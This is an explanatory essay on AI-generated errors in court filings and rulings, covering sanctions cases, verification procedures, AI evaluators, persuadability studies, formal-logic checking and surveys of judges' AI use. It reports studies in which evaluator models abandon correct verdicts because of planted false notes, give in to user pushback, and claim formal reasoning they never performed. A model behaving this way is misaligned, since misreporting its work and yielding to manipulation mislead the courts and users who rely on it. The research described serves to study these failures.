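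He found six more false quotations, for a total of seven. Two differed from the original by a single word ("policy" for "purpose" and "tortfeasor" for "defendant"), much like the synonyms that Liu and colleagues planted in their test. Others were more serious. The brief falsely quoted a New York court as saying that a plaintiff's decision to have surgery "does not constitute spoliation of evidence". That would have helped Brooks on spoliation (destroying or spoiling evidence), another disputed point, which Edwards had already decided against Brooks.

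In the same order, on 7 April 2026, Edwards partly granted the request that the bad citations supported. Citing other decisions, he barred Lowe's from telling the jury the amount of the earlier award, but left open whether it could mention the award at all. He denied two of the other four requests and postponed the remaining two.

Edwards imposed the penalty on 18 May. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes the second order, in which Edwards describes how the errors got into the brief. The lawyer, Paul Wilkins, had Claude write a draft and gave it to a law clerk, who found invented quotations. Wilkins then asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. Edwards fined him $1,000, and The Straits Times reported that he also had to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

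The clerk's check had worked, but the clerk had checked a draft that was never filed. A lawyer who changes a draft after the check has to repeat the check, especially if a language model makes the changes.

Edwards dealt with the lawyer's conduct separately from the legal question. If he had rejected the request because its citations were bad, the jury might have heard a figure that he thought it should not hear. To decide the question properly, he had to find the sound authority that the brief should have provided. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite hallucinations "because they were right on the merits".

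Lowe's investigated further after the April order. Mealey's *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing 'Systemic Issues'* (2026) reports that the company accused the whole firm of habitually misquoting and misstating the law, and asked Edwards to widen his inquiry. One of Brooks's lawyers replied that the court should ignore this unsolicited input.

### Procedures that test the reasoning

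Edwards could catch the errors in Brooks's brief by comparing it with the cited decisions. Judges have other ways to test whether an argument is coherent, but there is less evidence for them.

One is to question the lawyer in person. In the deposit case, the judge could ask the tenant's lawyer which page of *Lowe* excuses her client from showing a loss, whether the deadline would change if the tenant had left no forwarding address, and which decision is hardest for her side. A lawyer who has worked through the argument can usually answer. In 2025, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana put a lawyer named Pellegrin under oath and asked where a suspicious citation and quotation came from. He said he had used Google's Gemini, knew that such systems can hallucinate, and had not verified his sources.

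That exchange shows that questions can reveal whether a lawyer checked, but not that they can reveal bad reasoning. Answers can also be wrong, as in *Jordan*, where the Chicago Housing Authority's lead lawyer told the judge three times that the problem was limited to one case. Questioning also takes court time. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* reports that speakers at a Stanford conference described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings. Speakers there also said that three-quarters of litigants have no lawyer. A tenant without a lawyer may be unable to explain a sound argument.

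Judges can also issue a tentative ruling, which gives a provisional decision with reasons, and let both sides respond before it becomes final. The ruling shows the parties which steps the judge relies on. If the judge provisionally accepted the 30-day limit, the landlord's lawyer would know to cite section 12(2) instead of arguing about the wardrobe. The evidence that this practice helps is indirect. Confirming an objection usually takes less time than finding the flaw, and people in the debate experiments became more accurate after hearing both sides. Neither advantage applies if the landlord has no lawyer and doesn't understand the ruling. A judge who has put a view in writing may also be reluctant to drop it.

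Requiring the exact passage makes step 4 faster. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer that it would disregard citations without a page reference. A judge could go further and require a copy of the page. A summary would not be enough. In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) gave criminal justice students either an excerpt from a real decision or an AI-written summary of it, and asked both groups the same questions. The students with the summary could not answer correctly or fully, because it left out nuances of the decision. Law clerks have more training than these undergraduates, but they could not recover a missing qualification from a summary either.

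A copied page can still mislead if it contains only a passing remark, like the one in *Harlow* about lists sent by email.

The most demanding method is to work out an answer before reading the brief. The clerk starts with the question, the evidence and the statute, writes down a short answer with reasons, and then compares it with each side's argument. A clerk who read section 12 first would probably find the 60-day limit before being influenced by the brief's confident opening sentence, which gives the limit as 30 days. The clerk may also find *Reyes*, because the method includes the fresh search in step 6. The method takes too much work to use on every issue, so a judge would keep it for the one or two that determine the result.

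The experiments on wrong but coherent arguments, in which hurried readers accepted most of the wrong answers, give some reason to think this would help. But answering first does not fully protect a reader. In the debate experiments, participants gave their view before they heard anything, and one-sided advice still left them slightly less accurate. Those participants had done no research before answering, whereas a clerk who has read the statute has reasons to compare with the brief's and may be less likely to abandon a first answer.

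### Whether checking costs more than AI saves

Yuvaraj (2025), who teaches law at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that any efficiency gained from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so the net value for lawyers is often negligible. He says lawyers must verify everything because they owe the court honesty, the models do not understand whether a statement is true, and nobody can see how they reached it. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls the paradox a hypothesis, and he offers no measurements of the time lawyers spend.

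Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), the main reply to Yuvaraj, argues that verifying is already part of a lawyer's job. It says that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one from scratch. It also objects that Yuvaraj relies on dated studies and on general chatbots that no lawyer should use for research, and says that many litigators did not read their cases even before AI.

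A reader who has practised law for more than three decades replied in the comments that general chatbots' errors matter because lawyers do use them. He also pointed out that looking for an invented case can take a long time, because the search never finds anything, and that a lawyer also has to check for what the AI left out.

Part of this dispute is about what the lawyer would have done without AI. Suppose a model saves her eight hours of drafting on a brief with 40 citations, and each case takes 20 minutes to read. If she reads all 40 only because a model supplied them, the reading takes 13 hours and 20 minutes, and she loses more than five hours. If she would have read 30 of them in her own research, the extra reading takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and she saves more than four and a half hours. If she would have read none, which may be true of many litigators, according to the critique,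 she had been skipping reading that was already her duty, so AI did not create the extra work.

The answer also depends on the task. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which take little checking, from core legal work, which takes a lot. Checking was easier in one respect for the Minnesota students who worked faster with Gemini, because they had five sources in front of them and did not have to look for citations.

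Yuvaraj doubts that automated checking removes the work of verification, because the checking software may have the same two flaws. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* reports this part of his argument approvingly, and it is consistent with Verma's finding that models invent support for a citation. The argument is weaker for the simpler steps, since a database lookup or a text search can be transparent and doesn't require an understanding of the law. The paradox is therefore most convincing for the reading and reasoning in steps 4, 6 and 7, though no one appears to have measured how large it is there.

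In court, the person who saves time by using AI is often not the one who checks the output. Wilkins skipped a second review, and Edwards had to comb through the decisions. Even if AI saves lawyers time overall, it can take up more of judges' time if more filings arrive unchecked. A rule requiring filers to attach a copy of each cited page would return some of the work to them, since they would at least have to find the page.

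## Using AI systems to check legal reasoning

A court could use an AI evaluator, a language model that grades or checks text, to read the cited cases, test the inferences, and assess whether the tenant's argument holds. It could also use a model to translate the argument into formal logic, so that an ordinary program can check the proof.

### What an AI evaluator receives and returns

The simplest AI evaluator is a language model prompted with an argument and a question about it. *BenGER* (2026), a collection of tests in German law, gives the evaluator the task, a reference solution and the answer to grade, but does not disclose who wrote the answer. The evaluator then scores ten qualities, including the correctness of the result and the application of the law to the facts.

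Other designs give the evaluator different tasks. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) breaks a case into its legal issues and checks whether the answer mentions each one and decides it correctly. The evaluator in *BriefMe* (2025), a set of tests based on legal briefs, gives a score from 1 to 5 and a justification. Salinas and colleagues had their evaluator choose between two answers to a contracts question. A court could also ask an evaluator to list flaws or say who should win.

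A reference solution makes checking much easier. If the reference for the deposit case mentions the 60-day limit in section 12(2), the evaluator only has to notice that the brief leaves it out. In a live case nobody has written a reference, so the evaluator would have to find section 12(2) on its own. Even a good reference doesn't guarantee strict grading. GPT-4o had one when it overrated the Polish exam judgments, and Karp and colleagues report that the model differed most from the examining committee on the use of legal provisions and the flow of logic.

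### Validating an evaluator against experts

Researchers usually validate an evaluator by having experts grade some of the same texts and measuring how well the grades match. For *AppellateGen* (2026), a test of writing appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. Their scores correlated with the evaluator's at 0.45 for factual consistency, 0.71 for logical reasoning and 0.77 for consistency of the verdict. For a prediction that involved choosing a category, the paper reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

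κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper calls its kappa of 0.452 "substantial", but it is moderate on the scale researchers usually use.

The choice of model also matters. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* tested ten evaluators and found that strong Gemini and GPT models agreed well with lawyers, while weaker open models did not.

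In *BriefMe*, experts rated the grading itself. The evaluator's grades received an average rating of 4.6 for summaries of arguments and 4.9 for completions. Human assessors' grades received ratings between 2.4 and 4.2 for summaries and between 3.1 and 4.3 for completions. If the experts also saw the evaluator's written justifications, fluent explanations may have raised its ratings.

Agreement among several evaluators is weaker evidence. In the Human Rights Court study, Raina and colleagues found that three AI evaluators agreed with each other on thoroughness far more than the law students did (0.41 against 0.09, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Yet each evaluator matched the students' combined ratings only weakly. Models that learned from similar texts may share the same habits. Consistency has the same limit. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026)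 reports that GPT-5-nano, its evaluator for copyright disputes, applied the criteria consistently, but acknowledges that nobody had tested whether its scores matched what copyright lawyers or courts would decide.

Even perfect agreement with experts would not prove that an evaluator is right. Suppose 20 of 100 arguments rely on a case like *Lowe v. Carver* that does not support the point. The experts grade from the text alone and accept all 100. An evaluator that also accepts everything agrees with them 100% of the time and catches no errors. Another evaluator checks the cited cases and rejects the 20 bad arguments, but it agrees with the experts only 80% of the time, so researchers who chose by agreement would pick the first evaluator even though it is worse.

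The test by Han and colleagues covered whole arguments but relied on lawyers' grades, so it can't separate an evaluator's mistakes from the lawyers'. The citation tests by Liu and colleagues and by Verma avoided this problem by planting the errors.

### Judges, students and the public as the standard

An evaluator's score can also depend on which people researchers compare it with. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 American federal judges and with law students. The experiment simulated an appeal in an international war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o and the students followed precedent regardless of sympathy. Sympathy influenced the judges, who followed precedent less closely than GPT-4o and the students did.

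Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude wrote and they lightly edited, describes two of the attempts. They asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it explicitly to consider sympathy. The model still dismissed the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant.

Researchers validating GPT-4o on this task would therefore have found that it matched students well but judges poorly. The summary suggests that experienced judges know when strict adherence to precedent would be unjust. But a defendant's likeable character may have nothing to do with the legal question, in which case the judges were wrong to let sympathy influence them. The experiment can't settle this because it has no independently established correct answers.

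GPT-4o is now an old model, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the war crimes experiment with a 2026 model. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a related experiment on which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. This result is encouraging for questions with a definite answer, such as which deadline applies.

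Other work suggests that models don't always follow the letter of a rule. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) asked people and models whether someone had broken a rule when its wording and purpose conflicted. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man brings a well-trained guide dog, which violates the rule's wording but not its purpose. Another customer brings an unruly monkey, which violates the purpose but not the wording.

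A rule's wording and purpose both affected the answers of 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o. The researchers wrote new versions of the stories after the models' training ended. Both people and models gave the wording less weight in these versions, so the models were probably not just repeating published answers. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS gave more weight to purpose when set to reason for longer. Whether a model acts as a strict formalist therefore seems to depend on the task. Because the human participants were members of the public, the similarity between their answers and the models' is not evidence that the models would apply a rule as a court would.

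### Whether the better advocate wins

Researchers can measure whether an AI system's decision depends on who argues the case, even when a question like the wardrobe has no answer key. Suttle and Lillis did this in a short paper in April 2026 and extended the work in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*.

The researchers used 15 split appeal decisions, five from each of three jurisdictions. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The researchers then tested 20 decision-makers, which were language models of various sizes, some at two reasoning settings. Each decision-maker received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named a winner.

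The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random. If the quality of the arguments made no difference, each advocate would win about half of its contests. For any pair of advocates, the researchers defined persuadability as

p = |wins by A − wins by B| / (2 × number of trials).

If A wins 75 of 100 trials, p is 50/200, or 0.25, which is how far A's 75% win rate is from 50%.

All 20 decision-makers were persuadable. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the decision-maker. In the most unequal contests, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The highest rate occurred when DeepSeek's chat model was the decision-maker. When the large Claude, Gemini and GPT models decided, the rate was between 66% and 79%.

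The lower averages slightly exaggerate the effect. The formula does not account for which advocate won more often, so a chance difference in either direction counts as persuasion. With about 100 trials for each pair, a decision-maker that chose by coin toss would still score about 54% on average, which is the fair comparison for the 58%.

A low persuadability score can also be a bad sign. GPT-5-nano, at its minimal reasoning setting, had the lowest average score, but it changed its decision in 58% of trials when the researchers reversed the order of the two arguments. When they showed it only an argument for the side it had first rejected, it switched 82% of the time. It probably could not tell the stronger argument from the weaker one.

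Argument order affected the better models less. Reversing it changed the decision in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 14% to 18% for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of these changes may be ordinary randomness, which is no more a legal reason for a decision than argument order is. At its higher reasoning setting, Gemini gave its usual answer about 92% of the time when it saw no arguments, so two runs on the same case could differ up to 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08) without any change in order. Claude at its higher setting gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which would explain a difference of only about 6%, so order probably did affect its decisions.

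Suttle and Lillis also tried to separate legal content from rhetorical form. They gave some advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, then had each argue against a version of itself without the summary. The version with the summary won 51% to 68% of trials across the eight match-ups. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, benefited more than GPT-5.1. Content therefore made some difference, but only one of the eight results was clearly better than chance, and the test doesn't show how much of the stronger advocates' lead came from style.

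Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as did the AI decision-makers. The decision-makers consistently found GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last, so the decision-makers may respond to features that lawyers don't value. However, the graduates are an unreliable standard, because they agreed on only 100 pairs, when chance would have produced about 90 agreements (kappa = 0.116).

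The researchers also found that the way an argument is presented can affect whether a model changes its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher reasoning setting, changed its answer 11% of the time when shown an argument against it, but 55% of the time when the same kind of argument was presented as a user's reply. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in fewer than 20% of trials either way. If a clerk argues with a model until it agrees, the agreement may show only that the model gives in to users.

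Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, that the more persuadable a decision-maker is, human or artificial, the greater the advantage for people who can hire the best advocates. In the deposit case, that could be a landlord represented by a large law firm. But the study did not test the same arguments on human judges, so it doesn't show that they would be harder to persuade.

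### When a false note outweighs the evidence

An evaluator might be harder to mislead if it could look things up. An agentic evaluator can open files, run searches and test results before it decides. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied four such evaluators on programming, file, database and web research tasks. None of the tasks were legal, but each had a known correct verdict.

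Each evaluator judged an AI agent's work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a false note that a "domain expert" had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, and had the evaluator judge it three more times. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the evaluator had got right. In one example, an evaluator confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but still failed the work because the note said the expert had found it incomplete.

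In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. In other cases, evaluators invented support for the note or stopped looking once they found something consistent with it. The Claude models reversed more often in runs where they investigated more, but the correlations were weak, and difficult tasks may lead to both long investigations and doubtful verdicts.

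A note stating that the work contained an error influenced the evaluator much more than a note asking it to check for one. A confident note from an expert had the most effect, but even a note from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect without removing it, and they also made the evaluator ignore notes that would have corrected its mistakes.

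Court papers contain many such statements. A certificate under the Tenth Circuit's new rule states that a human has verified every authority, and a clerk's cover note may say that the citations look fine. No one appears to have tested whether these statements affect an evaluator. Until someone does, a court could remove certificates and earlier opinions about the citations from the papers it gives the evaluator, and ask "Does *Lowe* support this sentence?" instead of "The filer has confirmed that *Lowe* supports this sentence. Do you agree?"

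### Proving a conclusion in formal logic

Rhetoric has no effect on a formal proof. Someone translates the rule and the facts into logical statements, and a program called a solver checks whether the conclusion must be true if those statements are. In the deposit case, let D be the number of days the landlord took, L the legal limit, A the statement that the tenant left a forwarding address, and W the statement that the landlord owes the whole deposit.

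- A → L = 30 (if she left an address, the limit is 30 days)
- not A → L = 60 (if she left none, it is 60 days)
- D > L → W (if he took longer than the limit, he owes the whole deposit)
- D = 39

To test the tenant's conclusion, the solver assumes that W is false and looks for a contradiction. It finds none, because all four statements can be true without W if A is false and the limit is 60 days. This counterexample leaves her conclusion unproven and shows that it depends on whether she left a forwarding address. If the evidence shows that she did, the limit is 30 days. Since 39 is more than 30, W must be true, which contradicts the assumption and proves her conclusion.

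The evidence actually shows that she left no address, so her proof fails. But the solver still can't prove that the landlord may keep part of the deposit, because the third statement gives one reason he would owe all of it and doesn't rule out others. A lawyer would probably read the statute as making a missed deadline the only reason, but somebody has to write that assumption down.

A solver's result also depends on the accuracy of the translation. If the tenant's lawyer had encoded only section 12(1), with a fixed limit of 30 days, the solver would have found a logically valid proof that the landlord owes the whole deposit, even though that conclusion is legally wrong.

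Open terms are harder still. Suppose the tenant had left an address, a further section excused a landlord who had a "reasonable" cause for delay, and the landlord was waiting for a repair quote. The solver can prove that he owes the whole deposit unless he had reasonable cause, but not whether waiting for a quote is reasonable. The programmer could define reasonable cause as a delay of up to ten days outside the landlord's control. The solver could then complete the proof, but the programmer would have written a rule on a question that the legislature left to judges.

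### How well language models translate law into logic

Translating a statute into a formal language by hand takes a long time, so researchers want language models to do it. *Closing the Loop* treats the model's translation as uncertain. Its formal language extends Catala, a programming language for law that reflects how statutes state general rules and then add exceptions. *Law And Order* (2026), a paper on translating tax law, warns that a program can run without errors and still encode a different rule from the statute. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) notes that models often write fluent but incorrect logic.

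In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on real confidentiality agreements. Systems had to classify each conclusion as following from a contract clause, contradicting it, or neither. The researchers first regraded 400 examples from an existing dataset by strict logic. In 71 of them, a conclusion that earlier annotators had accepted depended on an unstated assumption. For example, one clause limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". It does not strictly follow that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose.

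Each model then answered in several ways: directly, by translating the text into logic and reporting the result itself, or by translating the text and leaving the result to a solver called Z3. The last two columns give the share of all examples in which the system accepted a conclusion that did not follow, excluding outright contradictions.

| Model | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, logic and model | Accuracy, logic and solver | Unsupported conclusions accepted, direct | Unsupported conclusions accepted, solver |
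|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 20.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 12.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 25.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 30.4% | 11.3% |

The solver let fewer unsupported conclusions through for every model, which is what a court would want from a check. But it was less accurate overall than the direct answer for every model except Claude. With the solver, two models scored below 48%, the score for answering "neither" every time. With DeepSeek's translations, the solver missed valid conclusions in 21.5% of all examples, compared with 9.8% for DeepSeek's direct answers. The errors reported in the paper do not account for all the lost accuracy, probably because some translations did not run. A translation that doesn't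 run can't accept an unsupported conclusion, so part of the drop in unsupported conclusions may come from examples that got no answer.

The most accurate method for Claude, Qwen and Llama was to let the model report the result of its own logic. But Wang and colleagues warn against trusting these reports, because all five models sometimes presented a conclusion as the result of formal reasoning they had not done, and a real solver reached a different result. A court that wants a proof should run the solver itself and keep the output.

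Faithful logic may also be stricter than the law, since lawyers accept many of the assumptions that the researchers removed. Even using the strict definitions, the two annotators agreed on only 81% of examples, and they disagreed mostly about whether a conclusion needed an extra assumption. A judge given a list of the missing assumptions could decide which ones to accept, but it would not help much if the solver answered only "unproven".

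Comparing several formal translations of the same law can reveal which assumptions affect the outcome. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models each turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of conditions joined by AND and OR. A solver then listed the combinations of facts for which two trees of the same provision gave different results, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned a selection of these into short stories for a lawyer to read. Trees with very similar structures still gave different results in many cases, so a reviewer who compared only the structures would have missed these differences.

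Some disagreements reflected real legal controversy. The models split about evenly on whether Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits the police from using an AI system to categorise people by race from biometric data, and legal commentators are also divided on this point. In the deposit case, one model might encode the tenancy as ending when the tenant hands back the keys, and another when she has also removed her belongings. The solver would then find the wardrobe dispute without anyone having to think of it first, and the judge would know that the question was open.

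The method has no correct answer to compare the trees with, and it relies on a language model to match concepts across trees. Vernie and Grabmair could test whether that matching was consistent but not whether it was right. The method also cannot detect a mistake that every model makes. If all nine left out section 12(2), their trees would all give a 30-day limit, and the solver would find no disagreement.

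## When the court's own draft is machine-written

Judges, law clerks and interns use language models, as the parties do, and an error in the court's own draft can become part of a ruling.

### Why errors in a ruling are harder to catch

Suppose the tenant's lawyer removed *Nairn v. Stott* from her brief because a higher court had overruled it. A law clerk then has a language model draft the ruling, and the draft includes the *Nairn* penalty of twice the deposit. The landlord's lawyer hasn't argued against the penalty because nobody asked for it. If the judge signs the draft, the landlord owes the penalty, and his lawyer can object only after the landlord has lost.

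Most of the checks on a brief don't apply to a ruling. Under Rule 11, a judge can fine a lawyer for citing a case without looking it up, but nobody can use the rule to fine a judge for doing the same. The winning party has little reason to report a mistake that helped them. The losing party has a reason, but must either ask the judge who made the mistake to correct it or pay for an appeal, and may not notice the mistake without a lawyer. Until it is corrected, lawyers in other cases can cite the ruling.

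### The orders of Judges Neals and Wingate

On 23 July 2025, two federal trial judges took down orders that their staff had prepared with AI and that contained serious errors. In October, Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges what had happened. They replied through the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix. Grassley (2025) listed the errors that the defendants' lawyer had reported in the opinion. It attributed two statements to the defendants that, according to their lawyer, nobody had accused them of making. It also attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and said that courts had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them. That last error was particularly serious because it made cases that might have helped CorMedix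 appear to support the shareholders.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. This appears to be the Mississippi case that a federal appeals court later reassigned to another judge. The committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law and references to people who did not appear in the case among the errors in the two orders. Those errors presumably come from Wingate's order, since they are not on the CorMedix list.

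The table follows the accounts in the letters of Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025).

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool and purpose | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, to help draft from public documents in the case |
| Chambers rule at the time | A spoken ban on generative AI for research and drafting | None mentioned |
| Review that staff skipped | Several levels of review, including cite-checking tools | Several levels of review, including cite-checking tools |
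| Who reported the errors | The defendants' lawyer, in a letter | The defendants, in a motion nobody opposed |
| Days before the order came down | 23 | 3 |
| What the judge changed | A written AI policy and stricter review | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases |

In both cases the losing side found the errors. Neither judge reports that the winning side noticed anything.

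Wingate had earlier described his order's mistakes as "clerical". He told the Administrative Office he meant that his staff had failed to confirm certain information, and that the core legal reasoning and the result were sound. It is hard to separate the mistakes from the reasoning if the order misquoted the law it was blocking, because a court has to know what a statute prohibits before it can decide whether to block it.

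Neals issued a new opinion on 19 August and again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Grassley complained that it did not mention the withdrawn opinion, and Neals replied by quoting a footnote that did. The quoted text says that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" but mentions neither the errors nor ChatGPT. The law may have favoured the shareholders all along, or the first opinion may have influenced the second, so the unchanged result doesn't show that the errors were harmless.

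### Whether the new procedures would have helped

Neals had already prohibited the intern's use of AI. Neals says the intern acted without permission or disclosure and broke the law school's rules. Putting the ban in writing makes it harder to misunderstand, but someone who hides their use of AI can still ignore it.

Wingate's procedure doesn't require knowing whether anyone used AI. Staff could not print an invented case like *Brandt v. Osei*. But the second clerk would still have to read *Lowe v. Carver*, and *Reyes v. Lunt* would not be in the bundle.

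But both judges say the usual review never happened, and neither explains how an early draft was filed in his name. Adding steps to the review won't catch a draft that skips it. A court could close that gap by having its filing office refuse any opinion without a checklist signed by the reviewing clerk. Wingate's attachments may partly serve this purpose, because a draft without its printed cases is visibly unfinished.

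### *Shahid v. Esaam*

A court can also take invented cases from a party and put them into its own ruling. In October 2023, Nimat Shahid asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce. She argued that her husband should not have been allowed to notify her of the case by publication, usually a newspaper notice. The court refused. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) wrote for the Court of Appeals of Georgia that the trial court had used "an order that relied upon non-existent case law".

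*Georgia Court Confronts Lawyer's Apparent Use of AI* (Freed, 2025) reports that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, cited fictitious cases when she opposed the petition, and that two of them ended up in the order. Winning lawyers in American courts often draft the order for the judge to sign. If Lynch did so here, the judge adopted one side's argument as the court's reasoning by signing it. If the court wrote the order itself, somebody in chambers copied her citations without finding out that the cases did not exist.

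Lynch cited more fake cases in her appeal brief, including some to support the claim that a party can recover the legal fees of an appeal. The appeal judges vacated the order, imposed a penalty on Lynch and told the trial court to hold a new hearing, which Shahid got only because she appealed. Their ruling came 20 months after Shahid filed her petition.

Another Georgia trial judge has since addressed this route directly. In July 2026, *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026) extended citation certificates to the proposed orders that lawyers and self-represented parties submit. This makes sense, because a false citation in a proposed order becomes the court's own once the judge signs it.

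### How many federal judges use AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of federal judges. Of the 502 judges randomly selected, 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

The judges' most common use of AI was legal research, which 30.0% reported. A larger share, 39.8%, said that others in their chambers used AI for research. Only two judges (1.8%) said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and the same share said they used it to make decisions.

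The judges who answered the survey may differ from those who didn't. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, and judges who draft opinions with ChatGPT may have preferred not to say so. The study's margin of error, about 9 percentage points, covers only random sampling error. Sixty-nine judges reported using a tool. If none of the 390 who didn't respond had ever used one, the true share in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. The real figure is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but narrowing the range from this survey requires assuming that the judges who didn't respond resemble those who did.

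Fifteen judges also contradicted themselves, reporting in one answer that they used particular AI tools and in another that they did not use AI in their work. Judges may know even less about their staff's use of AI. Neals's intern told nobody about using ChatGPT, so a judge in Neals's position would have reported no AI use in chambers.

A third of the judges permit AI in chambers, 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it and 24.1% have no official policy. The categories overlap in practice. Some judges who permit AI don't allow it for drafting, and one who prohibits it still lets clerks use it for research on Westlaw.

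One judge described a clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI system to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the system cited were fake, which the clerk could tell because she had already done the research. Another judge, whose caseload has ranged from 3,500 to 5,500 cases, expects to miss invented cases and quotations in briefs unless the opposing lawyer points them out. A judge who relies on opposing lawyers to catch such errors has nobody to catch them in the court's own draft.

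### The Pakistani experiment

The largest study of judges using a language model comes from Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial judges. They based it on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected it to about 128,000 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. For each question, it retrieves ten passages and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

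The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. The first group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT and six lectures on how to use it in court work, including how to check its answers against the sources. A second group of 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology. The remaining 182 took the general course without access to JudgeGPT. Judges who attended the JudgeGPT lectures submitted about 212 prompts on average, compared with about 25 for those who had JudgeGPT but took the general course.

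Courts where more judges had the tool and the targeted training resolved more cases. A district with the median share of such judges, about 20%, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case fell slightly.

Mehmood and colleagues got the 6.3% figure by comparing how output changed in districts with more or fewer judges from the first class, which trained in March and April 2024. They did not compare the three groups of judges because court records were available only for whole districts, and only up to the end of 2024, before the control group started its course. Districts looked similar at the outset, and randomly reshuffling the assignments rarely produced such a large effect. But judges volunteered for the programme, so a district's share of judges from the first class may partly reflect how keen its judges were.

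The effect is also surprisingly large. If 20% of a district's judges produced the whole 6.3% increase, each would have had to resolve about 31% more cases. Judges with the targeted course averaged only about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks, while judges in the study decided about 115 cases a month. Five prompts could save a lot of time if each helped with a long judgment, but something else may explain part of the increase.

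Mehmood and colleagues also classified what judges asked JudgeGPT to do. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already decided what to say and wanted help writing it. In another fifth, the judge handed over more of the decision, for example by asking the model to assess what the outcome should be or to write the reasoning without much guidance. The paper concludes that judges did not use JudgeGPT as an "autonomous decision-maker". That may describe most use, but the last group of prompts is a sizeable exception.

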